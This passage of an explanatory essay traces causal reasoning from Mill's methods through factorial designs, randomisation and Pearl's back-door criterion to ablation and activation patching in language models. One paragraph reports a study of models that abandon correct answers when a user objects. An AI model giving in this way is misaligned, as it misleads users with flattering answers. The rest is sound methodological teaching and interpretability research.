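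The premises also affect how much confidence a result deserves. Norton's *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002) groups Mill's methods with other inferences from known instances to general claims. He objects that the form of such an inference doesn't show how strong it is, since one instance may settle a question and a hundred may offer slight support. Stating the premises makes clear that an elimination is only as reliable as the belief that the list of candidate causes is complete and that the effect has one deterministic cause.

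### Three methods applied to a training recipe

Suppose a chat model has a verbal quirk, such as a pet word, and its developers suspect three training components of causing it: P, a reward for a playful persona; S, a set of example chats; and F, a collection of forum text. They train four models and count the quirk as present if it appears in at least 5% of a model's answers.

| Recipe | P: persona reward | S: chat examples | F: forum text | Quirk |
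|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS | yes | yes | no | yes |
| PF | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PSF | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SF | no | yes | yes | no |

The method of agreement rules out the forum text, because PS shows the quirk but was not trained on that text. It also rules out the chat examples, because PF shows the quirk without them. Only the persona reward remains. PSF also shows the quirk, but its training included all three components, so it cannot rule out any of them.

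PSF has the quirk and SF does not, and the two recipes differ only in the persona reward. By the method of difference, the reward is the cause or a necessary part of it. Comparing PS with SF would not support this conclusion, because they differ in both the reward and the forum text. The joint method can't be used here because it requires at least two recipes without the quirk, and only SF lacks it.

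For concomitant variation, the developers keep S and F unchanged and vary the weight of the reward, which sets how strongly the reward influences training.

| Weight of P | Answers with the quirk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 21% |

The figures lie on a straight line:

percentage of answers with the quirk = 1 + 20 × weight

Mill explained that if an effect shrinks towards a limit above zero as its supposed cause shrinks to nothing, the limit measures what other causes contribute. In this series the limit is 1%, so at full weight the reward seems to account for 20 of the 21 percentage points. Mill also warned against extending a numerical relation too far beyond the observations. Extended to a weight of 5, this one would predict the quirk in 101% of answers, which is impossible.

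All three methods point to the persona reward, and the developers might reasonably feel sure of it.

### The batch that was not on the list

Now suppose the script that switched on the persona reward also added text written by an older model with the same quirk to the training data. The script added text in proportion to the weight of the reward, so a model trained at half weight received half as much. The text produced the quirk, and the reward had no effect on the quirk.

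The method of agreement fails because PS and PF share two things, the reward and the batch. Mill's canon applies only when the cases have only one circumstance in common, so the developers were not justified in using it, although they could not have known this from their table.

The method of difference fails because PSF and SF also differ in two ways. The conclusion that the reward is at least a necessary part of the cause is false, because a model trained on the batch without the reward would still show the quirk.

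Concomitant variation fails because the batch grew in step with the weight. The straight line that seemed to describe the effect of the reward describes the effect of the batch just as well. Mill's fifth canon, strictly read, still holds because the reward is connected with the quirk through a fact of causation, namely that one setting in the script controlled both the reward and the batch. But the canon doesn't establish whether the reward produces the quirk, which is what the developers wanted to know. Mill said that only an experiment that holds the other antecedents constant can establish that.

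The batch is a confounder that causes the same error in all three methods. All three conclusions depend on the same incomplete list, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and a fourth method that used this list would have been no better.

Mill foresaw this kind of mistake, writing that even in a well-made experiment the effect may come from "the means employed to produce the change" and not from the change. His remedy was further experiments. The developers need to test two more recipes that include S and F, one with the reward but not the batch, and one with the batch but not the reward. They already know that the quirk appears when the reward and the batch are both present and doesn't appear when both are absent, so they can clearly interpret each possible pair of results.

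| Reward without batch | Batch without reward | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| quirk | no quirk | The reward is responsible. |
| no quirk | quirk | The batch is responsible. |
| quirk | quirk | Either is enough. |
| no quirk | no quirk | Both are needed. |

If the model trained with the reward had written the batch, the reward would be an indirect cause of the quirk. ChatGPT's own answers helped to spread its goblins in a similar way. Leaving the reward out from the beginning would prevent the quirk, but leaving it out later while keeping the saved text would not.

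### Plurality of causes

The last two rows of that table don't fit the premise of a single cause, and Mill devoted a chapter to such cases. He wrote that the same effect, such as death, can have different causes on different occasions. He called this plurality of causes and considered it a characteristic weakness of the method of agreement.

The four recipes show why. If the developers had trained models only on PS and PF, the chat examples might have caused the quirk in one model and the forum text in the other, and the reward might have had no effect in either. The SF model rules this out, because it was trained on both the chat examples and the forum text and has no quirk. More cases of agreement would also have helped. If the quirk appeared in ten models whose recipes had nothing in common but the reward, the reward could be irrelevant only if the quirk had a different cause in nearly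 every one.

Mill thought the number of cases mattered only for ruling out plural causes. He held that adding cases of the same kind proves nothing new, and that one case lacking a circumstance all the others share is more useful than any number of cases that have it. For the developers, one recipe without the hidden batch would be more useful than a hundred with it. Mill did allow for repeating an experiment to check the facts, but he considered two cases, one with the effect and one without, enough to use the method of difference rigorously. Two cases are usually not enough for AI models, because results vary with the random seed.

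Mill also claimed that plurality of causes does not affect the method of difference. This holds when removing something makes the effect disappear, because the thing removed was needed in that case even if other causes can produce the effect elsewhere, but it fails when the effect survives. If the reward and the batch are each enough to produce the quirk, the quirk is overdetermined, and a model trained with only one of them will still have it. A researcher who removed one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

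One of Mill's principles can lead to this error. He based the method of agreement on the axiom that a circumstance has no causal connection with a phenomenon if one can exclude it "without prejudice to the phenomenon". Two chapters later he wrote that a cause may produce an effect that could have occurred without it, so the axiom holds only where the effect has a single possible cause. In an ablation, the loss of a behaviour is good evidence that the missing component contributed to it, but its survival is much weaker evidence that the component did not.

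### Intermixture of effects

Mill's other difficulty was that causes may act together on one effect, which he said they do in two ways. Some add up, as forces do. If one force pushes a body west and an equal one pushes it east, the body stays where it is, although both have acted in full. Others combine as chemicals do. The properties of water can't be predicted from those of hydrogen and oxygen alone, so one has to experiment on the two together.

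Both have counterparts in training. One dataset may make a quirk more common and another may make it rarer by the same amount, so a model trained on both seems unaffected by either. Mill advised stating causal laws as tendencies. The first dataset still tends to produce the quirk while the second dataset offsets it, just as a heavy balloon still tends to fall while the air holds it up. The chemical case is an interaction, as when a reward and a batch of text produce a quirk only together. Mill had no way to measure how much each of several causes contributes. Statisticians developed methods for this in the following century.

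Mill thought his methods were harder to apply when the effects of several causes add together, because the separate effects can't be distinguished in the total. He illustrated this with a question much like Avicenna's, whether mercury cures a given disease.

Mill argued that comparing patients who had recovered would not show whether mercury cures a disease. Many things help people recover, so some patients would get well without mercury and others would take it and stay ill. Careful hospital records might show slightly more recoveries with mercury than without, but Mill considered such a result almost worthless to medical theory. He thought experiments on patients were little better. If a physician gives a patient mercury and compares the patient's condition before and after, other causes have also been at work in the meantime. If the physician compares two patients, they are never alike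 in every other way, and no one could know it if they were. Mill made exceptions for a few remedies, including quinine and lime juice, that are powerful enough to usually work despite any opposing causes. Otherwise he preferred to establish the laws of the separate causes, calculate their combined effect, and check the result against experience.

Mill was too pessimistic about medicine, because he did not consider assigning the treatment at random to large groups of patients. His reasons apply even less to AI models, because developers can retrain from the same seed to get the pair of nearly identical cases that he called "chimerical" for patients. His more basic requirement, to know all the circumstances before introducing a new one, is still hard to meet, as the hidden batch shows.

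### Whewell's objection

In the *System of Logic*, Mill attacked the philosophy of science of William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar who invented the word "scientist". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Whewell had discussed induction with Herschel since their student days, over "Philosophical Breakfasts" in the winter of 1812 to 1813. Whewell replied to Mill in *Of Induction* (1849) that the methods "take for granted the very thing which is most difficult to discover".

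Whewell meant the step of reducing complicated facts to Mill's letters. Cases in nature are not already labelled *A B C*, and Whewell asked what the letters would have been for the paths of the planets or the bending of light before anyone had made those discoveries. Kepler found that the orbits of the planets are all ellipses, but he could see this agreement only after he applied the idea of an ellipse to the recorded positions. Whewell wrote that calling this finding a point of agreement is like saying that an officer who drills his men until they move together has found something in which they agree. He added that Mill had not tested the methods on a wide range of established discoveries, and had taken too many examples from recent work in physiology that other scientists had yet to confirm.

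Mill answered in later editions. He accepted that the hardest part is obtaining the evidence and putting it into the right form, but he pointed out that critics had made the same complaint about the syllogism, the standard form of deductive argument. Solving a geometry problem is harder than checking a solution, but people still need to be able to check. Even if the four methods never led to a discovery, Mill wrote, they would still be "the sole methods of Proof". He also answered the challenge about historical cases by assigning the planetary paths to the method of agreement and every chemical analysis to the method of difference. In turn, he said that Whewell was content with a hypothesis as long as it fitted the facts and no simpler one did, and so did not see why induction needed proof at all.

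Mill's distinction between discovery and proof answers part of the objection well. An engineer might suspect the persona reward on a hunch, and the comparison of PSF with SF would be just as sound. But the distinction does not help when the list of possible causes is incomplete, because the proof depends on the list being complete. The developers applied the methods correctly to their table and still reached a false conclusion, and checking their work against Mill's canons would not have revealed the omitted batch.

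Even a complete list can be wrong if its items are too broad. "Forum text" might cover a thousand discussions of which only ten matter, and "persona reward" combines a scoring rule, a set of prompts and some extra training. The developers must also decide whether the quirk is one word or a whole style of joke. They have to choose these concepts before they can apply Mill's methods.

Mill observed that arrangements people have made are much easier to analyse than those they find in nature, which gives AI developers an advantage over Kepler. Everything that goes into a training run passes through a computer, so a developer with full records can compare the files for PSF and SF and list every difference. That comparison would have revealed the batch of model-written text, but the developers would still have had to decide whether to count the batch as one circumstance or many.

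## Interaction, randomisation and confounding, 1920s to 2000s

In the twentieth century, philosophers and statisticians worked out how to handle causes that act in combination, which Mill's methods handle badly. They also found that randomisation can partly make up for an incomplete list of circumstances.

### Part of a sufficient set

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) replaced Mill's single cause with the looser idea of an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But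 it was sufficient in combination with the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and those two would not have been sufficient without it.

In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of an effect if the effect occurs exactly when this is true:

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*

*X* stands for the other conditions *A* needs to produce the effect, and *Y* for all the other ways of producing it. Neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. An investigator can know that *A* has this role without being able to specify *X* and *Y*.

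Mackie used this formula to show what the method of difference proves. The PSF and SF recipes, for example, differ only in the persona reward. PSF produces the quirk, so it must contain a set of conditions sufficient for the quirk. SF doesn't produce the quirk, so it contains no such set. The sufficient set in PSF must therefore include the reward, because otherwise SF would contain it too. The argument doesn't rule out the chat examples or the forum text, either of which may be needed alongside the reward.

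If the two recipes differ in several ways, the same reasoning shows that at least one of the differences matters. Mackie thought that discovery often proceeds this way, as when people find that wine intoxicates and later that the alcohol in it is responsible. Mackie's account is a better answer to Whewell than Mill's own, because it lets researchers start with a crude category such as "forum text" and divide it up later.

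What counts as the cause also depends on the comparison. In Mackie's example, a dose of radiation may be the cause of a man's skin cancer if we compare him with his earlier self, but it can't be if we compare him with other men who received the same dose and stayed healthy. Similarly, a reward may explain why a model has a quirk that its predecessor lacked, but not why it has a quirk that another model trained with the same reward lacks.

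Mackie's account has trouble with overdetermination. In one example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it. Either would have started the fire, so neither was needed. On Mackie's analysis, neither caused the fire, although the pair did, and he thought that ordinary speakers would hesitate too. He was more confident that two criminals, Smith and Jones, caused a crime even though their boss would have sent other men if they had refused the job. Some trained networks make up for a missing attention head in a similar way. In both examples, the outcome would still occur if one cause were removed, so a removal test can't distinguish Smith and Jones from an innocent bystander.

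### Two components, four models

Statisticians measure how causes combine by comparing the results of every combination. Suppose researchers train four models, one without components A and B, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both, and record the percentage of each model's answers that show some behaviour. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| Trained with | If A and B reinforce each other | If A and B are redundant |
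|---|---|---|
| neither | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 3% | 20% |
| B only | 4% | 20% |
| both | 20% | 20% |

Start with the components that reinforce each other. Removing A from the full recipe lowers the rate from 20% to 4%, a loss of 16 points. Removing B lowers it to 3%, a loss of 17. The losses add up to 33 points, but the full model is only 18 points above the model with neither component. The calculation has counted something twice, and the interaction shows what:

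interaction = both − A only − B only + neither = 20 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 15

By itself, A adds 1 point and B adds 2. The other 15 points appear only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates them.

This formula comes from agriculture. In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) used it for fertiliser experiments at Rothamsted, an English research station. By convention he halved the result, which would give 7.5 here. He also defined a component's main effect as the average of its effects with and without the other component. For A, that is the average of 1 and 16, or 8.5. For B, it is the average of 2 and 17, or 9.5. These main effects do add up to 18.

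They are also the Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join. With two components, the Shapley values match Yates's main effects. With three or more, they can differ. If a behaviour worth 12 points appears only when three components are all present, the Shapley values are 4 points each and add up to 12, whereas the main effects are 3 points each and leave 3 points to a three-way interaction. Researchers also use Shapley values to assign credit to individual training examples.

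When the components are redundant, removing either one leaves the rate at 20%. The interaction is 20 − 20 − 20 + 2 = −18, negative because the two together add 18 points less than the sum of their separate effects. Each component contributes 18 points if added first and nothing if added second, so each has a Shapley share of 9 points, the average of the two.

Those shares are almost the same as the 8.5 and 9.5 for the reinforcing pair, but the repairs differ. Removing either component nearly eliminates the behaviour when the two reinforce each other, but the developers have to remove both when they are redundant. A Shapley share is a reasonable way to divide credit, but the developers need the four rates to predict what a removal will do.

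The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Yates warned that the rule of adding effects is "provisionally imposed by the statistician" and is not in the data. Suppose the rate is 2% with neither component, 4% with one, 6% with the other and 12% with both. If effects add, the interaction is 4 points. If they multiply, there is no interaction, because one component doubles the rate and the other triples it, which gives 12%. The reinforcing pair still interacts when effects are multiplied, because its separate effects would give only 6%, far below 20%.

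One of Yates's experiments shows how removing one factor at a time can mislead. He compared the yields of peas grown with nitrogen, potash, both or neither, measured in pounds over six plots for each treatment.

| Fertiliser | Yield |
|---|---|
| neither | 317.3 |
| nitrogen only | 365.1 |
| potash only | 307.5 |
| both | 327.1 |

An experimenter who started with both fertilisers and left out each in turn would see the yield rise by 38.0 pounds without potash and fall by 19.6 pounds without nitrogen. Yates wrote that this experimenter would rightly give up potash but would think the benefit of nitrogen "quite trivial". Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds when used without potash. The interaction was not statistically significant, so it may have been noise. But most ablations use the design that Yates criticised, starting with everything and removing one thing at a time.

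### The price of trying every combination

Ronald Fisher, who had joined Rothamsted in 1919, argued in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", a passage that Yates quotes with approval. Fisher meant a factorial design, in which the experimenter tries every combination of the factors. Many agricultural researchers of the 1920s believed instead that an experiment should ask Nature one question at a time, a view Fisher considered "wholly mistaken".

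One component gives two recipes, one with it and one without. Each further component doubles the number, because every recipe can include it or leave it out. Testing every combination of *k* components takes 2^*k* training runs, while removing them one at a time takes *k* + 1. The costs in the last column are calculated at $14,000 a run, roughly the cost of the post-training specific to Olmo 3's plain conversational version.

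| Components | Runs for single removals | Runs for a full design | Cost of the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | $112,000 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | $1.8 million |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | $14.3 million |
| 16 | 17 | 65,536 | $918 million |

These figures allow only one seed per recipe, but a factorial design needs fewer repeats than removing one component at a time, because every run helps to measure every component. With three components and eight runs, it compares four models that have a given component with four that lack it. If σ² is the variance between runs of the same recipe, the variance of the estimated main effect is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. If the same eight runs were used to train two models on the full recipe and two on each of the three single removals, each comparison would have only two models on each side, and the variance would be σ², twice as large.

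Another advantage of factorial designs, as Walker (1938) points out in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, is that a conclusion about one factor has a wider basis if the experimenter varied the other factors than if they stayed constant. Mill wanted everything else to be the same, which makes the cause clear in one case but gives little evidence about other cases.

Most of the effects that a large factorial design measures are of little interest. With seven components, its 128 runs yield an overall average, 7 main effects, 21 interactions between pairs, and 99 interactions among three or more components. A fractional design uses fewer runs but cannot separate some of these effects. For example, a team might test A, B and C in four runs instead of eight, including C only when A and B are both present or both absent. Suppose that C does nothing and A and B are the reinforcing pair.

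| A | B | C | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 2% |
| yes | no | no | 3% |
| no | yes | no | 4% |
| yes | yes | yes | 20% |

The models with C average 11% and those without it average 3.5%, so C seems to add 7.5 points. All of this difference comes from the interaction between A and B. Statisticians call C's effect and this interaction aliases, because the team can't separate them with this design. In the four recipes that the team skipped, C would seem to subtract 7.5 points, and the full design would correctly show that C has no effect.

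Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, grade such designs by "resolution". At resolution III, main effects are aliases of interactions between pairs, as in the table. This grade needs the fewest runs and can cover seven components in eight. Resolution IV separates main effects from pair interactions, but pair interactions can still be aliases of one another. At resolution V, main effects and pair interactions are all separate from one another, and pair interactions are aliases only of interactions among three or more components. Box and Hunter also describe designs that screen 16 variables in 32 runs. If no more than three of the 16 matter, the 32 runs include every combination of those three, whichever three they are.

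These savings depend on the higher-order interactions being small. Box and Hunter justified this assumption by the smoothness of many physical responses, but advised experimenters to treat it as tentative and run further fractions where the results were ambiguous. The assumption is harder to justify for training components. A model might develop a habit only if its training includes a reward that favours the habit, prompts that give occasion for it and text that contains the wording, which would be a three-way interaction.

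### Using chance to make comparisons fair

A recipe's rate varies from run to run, much as crop yields vary from plot to plot, although each recipe so far has had one fixed rate. In 1923 the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman found a clear way to describe this problem, in a paper published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*.

Neyman imagined listing the yield that each crop variety would give on every plot of a field. Statisticians now call these yields potential outcomes. He pictured an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot with the potential yield written on it. A plot can grow only one variety at a time, so drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from the others. The goal is to estimate the difference between the average yields in two urns. Neyman showed that if the draws are random,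 the difference between the observed averages will equal the true difference on average.

The precision of the estimate depends partly on how closely the yields of the two varieties on the same plot are correlated. Field trials can't measure this correlation directly, because researchers can observe only one of the two yields on each plot. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, which usually overstates the uncertainty. AI developers can do better by training two models from the same seed, one with a component and one without it. But sharing a seed is not quite equivalent to sharing a plot, because removing data also changes what the model sees at later steps.

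Neyman assumed random draws from urns, whereas Fisher had experimenters assign treatments to plots at random. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, calls Fisher's 1926 essay the first careful discussion of why random assignment makes the estimate of error valid. Speed adds that Fisher could not then have pointed to one experiment successfully designed and analysed on his principles.

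An older trial at Rothamsted shows what can go wrong without randomisation. In the Hoosfield barley experiment, which began in 1852, the nitrogen treatments lay in strips across the field. Yates noted that if the soil improved from one end to the other, a fertiliser called rape cake could look the best even if nitrogen had no effect. All four rape-cake plots might outyield all four plots without nitrogen because of the soil alone. If chance had decided which four of the eight plots received rape cake, all 70 possible arrangements would have been equally likely. Plots given a useless fertiliser would then have had only a 1 in 70 chance of producing the four highest yields.

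This calculation doesn't require knowing why the plots differ. It covers soil, drainage, birds and anything else settled before the draw, so it partly frees the method of difference from Mill's complete list. The same arithmetic applies if researchers train one model with a component and one without. If the component does nothing, the model with it will still score higher half the time. With three models on each side, the chance that every model with the component outscores every model without it is one in 20, and with four on each side, one in 70. Randomisation also protects against changes in the laboratory. If developers train all the models that use a reward one week and all those that don't the next, a software update in between may look like an effect of the reward. Randomising the training order makes this unlikely.

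Chance may still produce a lopsided arrangement, and Speed writes that Fisher did not adequately address what to do then. Speed also notes that yields often vary far more from year to year than from plot to plot within one experiment. Similarly, repeating an AI ablation with many seeds on a single base model may measure the effect on that model precisely but provide little evidence about the effect on another.

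Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s made potential outcomes a general framework for studying causes. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, described the benefits of randomisation and discussed matching and other ways to control unwanted variation. Researchers need these methods other than randomisation when they study models that somebody else has already trained.

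### Seeing and setting

Suppose researchers survey 200 finished models, each built on one of two base models, G and H. Half of the 200 had component A in their fine-tuning. Models built on G show some behaviour in 20% of their answers and models built on H show it in 5%, with or without A. Developers who use G are more likely to include A than developers who use H.

| | Built on G | Built on H | Average rate |
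|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 80 models at 20% | 20 models at 5% | 17% |
| Without A | 20 models at 20% | 80 models at 5% | 8% |

A seems to add 9 points, although it has no effect. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes the mistake as confusing what one sees when a variable has some value with what would happen if one set it to that value. He represents a system as a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its direct causes and a random disturbance. In the survey, the presence of A depends partly on the base model. To set A, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged, which Pearl calls an atomic intervention. The presence of A then no longer carries any information about the base model.

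Researchers who can't intervene may still be able to calculate the result. If *x* is a value of the suspected cause, *y* the outcome and *z* a value of the confounder, then

P(*y* | set *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z*), summed over all values of *z*

Half of the 200 models use each base. With A, the formula gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. Without A, it also gives 12.5%, so the effect of A is zero.

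The formula is valid if the variables in *z* meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- None of them is an effect of the suspected cause.
- Together they block every path between the cause and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause.

The survey has one such path, A ← base model → behaviour, and adjusting for the base model blocks it. The effect of A is confounded as long as any path of this kind stays open. But adjusting for every available variable is not safe, because if two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable can open it.

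In Pearl's main example, farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate against eelworms, and they choose according to last year's infestation, which nobody measured. Simply comparing fumigated and untreated plots would give a biased result however many plots there were. Pearl shows that soil samples taken before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season would be enough to calculate the effect. But the calculation depends on a diagram of what affects what, which investigators draw from their own knowledge and Pearl does not claim to test. The conclusion can be wrong if the diagram omits an arrow, just as it can with Mill's methods if the list of circumstances is incomplete.

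### When one switch moves several things

A developer who chooses every treatment in a training run may still need diagrams, because control does not prevent confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a lecture by Rocke (2025), describes a chemist who runs a reaction only at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and at 200 degrees with 1.5% catalyst. The chemist sets both the temperature and the catalyst level, but their effects are "completely confounded".

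The script that switched on the persona reward also added a batch of model-written text, so their effects were confounded. In Pearl's terms, the developers set the script and not the reward, which left a back-door path open: reward ← script → batch → quirk. Randomly choosing which runs use the script would show that the script matters, but would not separate the effect of the reward from that of the batch. The adjustment formula would not help either, because it needs the rate of the quirk in models trained with the reward but without the batch, and no model was trained that way.

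Mackie explains why more runs of the same kind would not help. Repetition rules out coincidence. If another change happened to occur just as a piece of litmus paper went into a liquid, it is unlikely to occur again with the next ten pieces. But a change causally tied to the dipping will occur every time. Mackie would include it in a cluster called "the dipping", and the experiment would still show that something in the cluster matters. Likewise, the developers can be confident about the script as a whole while they look for ways to switch its parts separately.

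If the model trained with the reward had written the batch, the batch would be an effect of the reward, not a confounder. The first part of the back-door criterion would then rule out adjusting for it, because adjusting would hide the part of the reward's influence that passes through the recycled text.

Some changes can't be separated even in principle. Suppose a training set has 100 billion tokens, including 10 billion of code and 20 billion of forum text. If the developers delete the code and change nothing else, the total falls to 90 billion tokens and the share of forum text rises from 20% to about 22%. If they restore the total by adding more of everything else, the share of forum text still rises to about 22%, and its amount rises to about 22 billion tokens. If they replace the code with novels, they are comparing code with novels. They can't keep both the total and the amount of every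 other text the same. Many developers also tie the size of each parameter update to the planned length of the run, so a shorter run changes how strongly the model learns from the remaining text. An ablation of a dataset therefore measures its effect compared with a particular replacement, and a different replacement may give a different answer.

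## Removing layers, heads and neurons from a trained network, 1970s to 2026

Researchers can't delete a dataset from training without changing something else, but they can come very close to Mill's method of difference in a trained network. They run the network twice on the same text and switch off one component the second time. Everything before that component is identical in both runs, and there is no seed variance because no training takes place. The difficulty is deciding what to put in place of the missing component and interpreting what the rest of the network does without it.

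### A word borrowed from surgery

Experimenters have been removing brain tissue for more than two hundred years to find out what it does, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018). Galen used similar logic much earlier in his experiments on nerves. If damage to a region impairs a behaviour, neuroscientists assume that the region helps to produce it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation in neural networks as the same kind of intervention.

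*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, with introducing the word "ablation" for technical systems. The attribution seems sound, since Newell used the word in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems and AI researchers were already crediting him with it by 1988. But he was writing about programs that engineers had assembled from separate modules, without knowing how much each one contributed. His method needs a system that still works, if less well, when a module is missing. Many AI programs of the 1980s failed completely, so researchers sometimes replaced a sophisticated module with a simple one instead.

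The practice of damaging trained networks has a separate history, which *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) traces to psychologists' models of reading. In 1991 Hinton and Shallice damaged a small network, and it made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia. In 1993 Plaut and Shallice showed that damage could produce opposite patterns of impairment in a network that had no separate modules. A clear pattern of deficits is therefore weak evidence that a network is divided into separate modules.

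In deep learning, "ablation study" now covers both traditions. Most studies follow Newell and aim to show that a new module improves performance, as *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* points out. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) returned to the neuroscientists' approach and damaged two trained networks to learn how they organise knowledge.

### What to put in place of the missing part

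*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that adds three digits. The network might add the first two, store their sum, and then add the third. Suppose researchers think they have found the location where the sum is stored, and that it holds the sum as an ordinary number. When the input is 1, 2 and 3, that location holds 3 and the network outputs 6. The researchers can overwrite the stored 3 in several ways.

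| Method | Replacement for the stored 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3 |
| Mean ablation | 9, the average sum of two digits | 12 |
| Resample ablation | 14, saved from an input that began with 8 and 6 | 17 |

All three methods make the answer wrong, which shows that the place matters. The last result is more informative because 17 is the sum of 8, 6 and 3. If the output matches in this way for every pair of inputs, the place holds the sum of the first two digits.

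Resample ablation uses an unrelated input, since its purpose is to wipe out whatever the component was carrying. In activation patching, researchers choose an input that differs from the original in one respect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To test one attention head, researchers would take three steps:

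1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the head's output.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it favours "is" over "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, insert the saved output, let the later layers recompute, and record the preference again.

If the preference shifts towards "are", the head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers often measure the preference in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities.

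Mueller considers zero ablation generally unprincipled, but mean ablation and resampling can also put the network into an unnatural state. If the activities of two neurons always lie on a circle when plotted against each other, replacing both with their averages moves them to the centre of the circle, where they never are. A resampled value does occur in normal use, but perhaps never together with the values around it.

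These interventions are also slow. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of ways to locate and steer behaviours, call them the gold standard for finding the components responsible, but note that each component needs its own run, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number tested.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a form of patching, called causal tracing, to find where language models store facts. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model GPT-J completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. The researchers first save the network's internal states. Next they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Finally they repeat the noisy run, restore the saved state at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers:

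tracing effect = probability with the restored state − probability without it

The results suggested that feed-forward blocks retrieve a fact while the network processes the subject's name, and that attention heads later carry it to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also built ROME, an editing method that makes a model give a new, false answer by altering one matrix in one feed-forward block. They used the average tracing results to choose the layer, and the edits worked well there, which looked like good evidence that tracing had found the right layer.

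Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it at several layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Edits did not generally score higher at layers with a larger tracing effect, as would be expected if a fact is easiest to change where the network stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

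Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, and the average was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer probably explained 94.7% of it mainly because edits at the last layer did worse. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets. They also invented four other editing tasks. Tracing predicted success best in the task most like tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Even in that task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

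One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same running state, so an edit at one layer can override a fact that the network retrieves at another. Tracing would then locate the fact correctly but still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Successful edits are also weaker evidence of where a behaviour is located than they seemed, because they show only that editing a part of the network can change the behaviour.

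Researchers still locate behaviours before trying to change them, but some now check more carefully whether the location matters. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. They looked for a direction (a fixed pattern across the numbers in the network's state) that was stronger when a model was about to give in. On questions it had not been fitted to, the direction had to rank a case of giving in above a case of holding firm at least 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Directions in three larger models passed this test, but those in five models with up to 3 billion parameters did not.

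Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B, where it had passed the test most clearly, reduced the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter. As a check, the researchers also removed a direction that had failed the test from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and one that had barely passed from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports no effect in either case and concludes that a direction's score on the test predicts whether it has a causal effect. The evidence is good for Llama, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 4.8. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B remains possible.

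### A switch in the wrong place

The method of difference assumes that the experimenter knows which circumstance has changed. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program and found that it was not switching off the heads it was supposed to.

GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head produces 64 numbers. The layer puts all 768 numbers in a row, multiplies them by a matrix that mixes the heads together, and adds the result to the running state. To switch off a head, a program has to zero its 64 numbers before the mixing. The faulty program zeroed 64 numbers after the mixing, which removed a small piece of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

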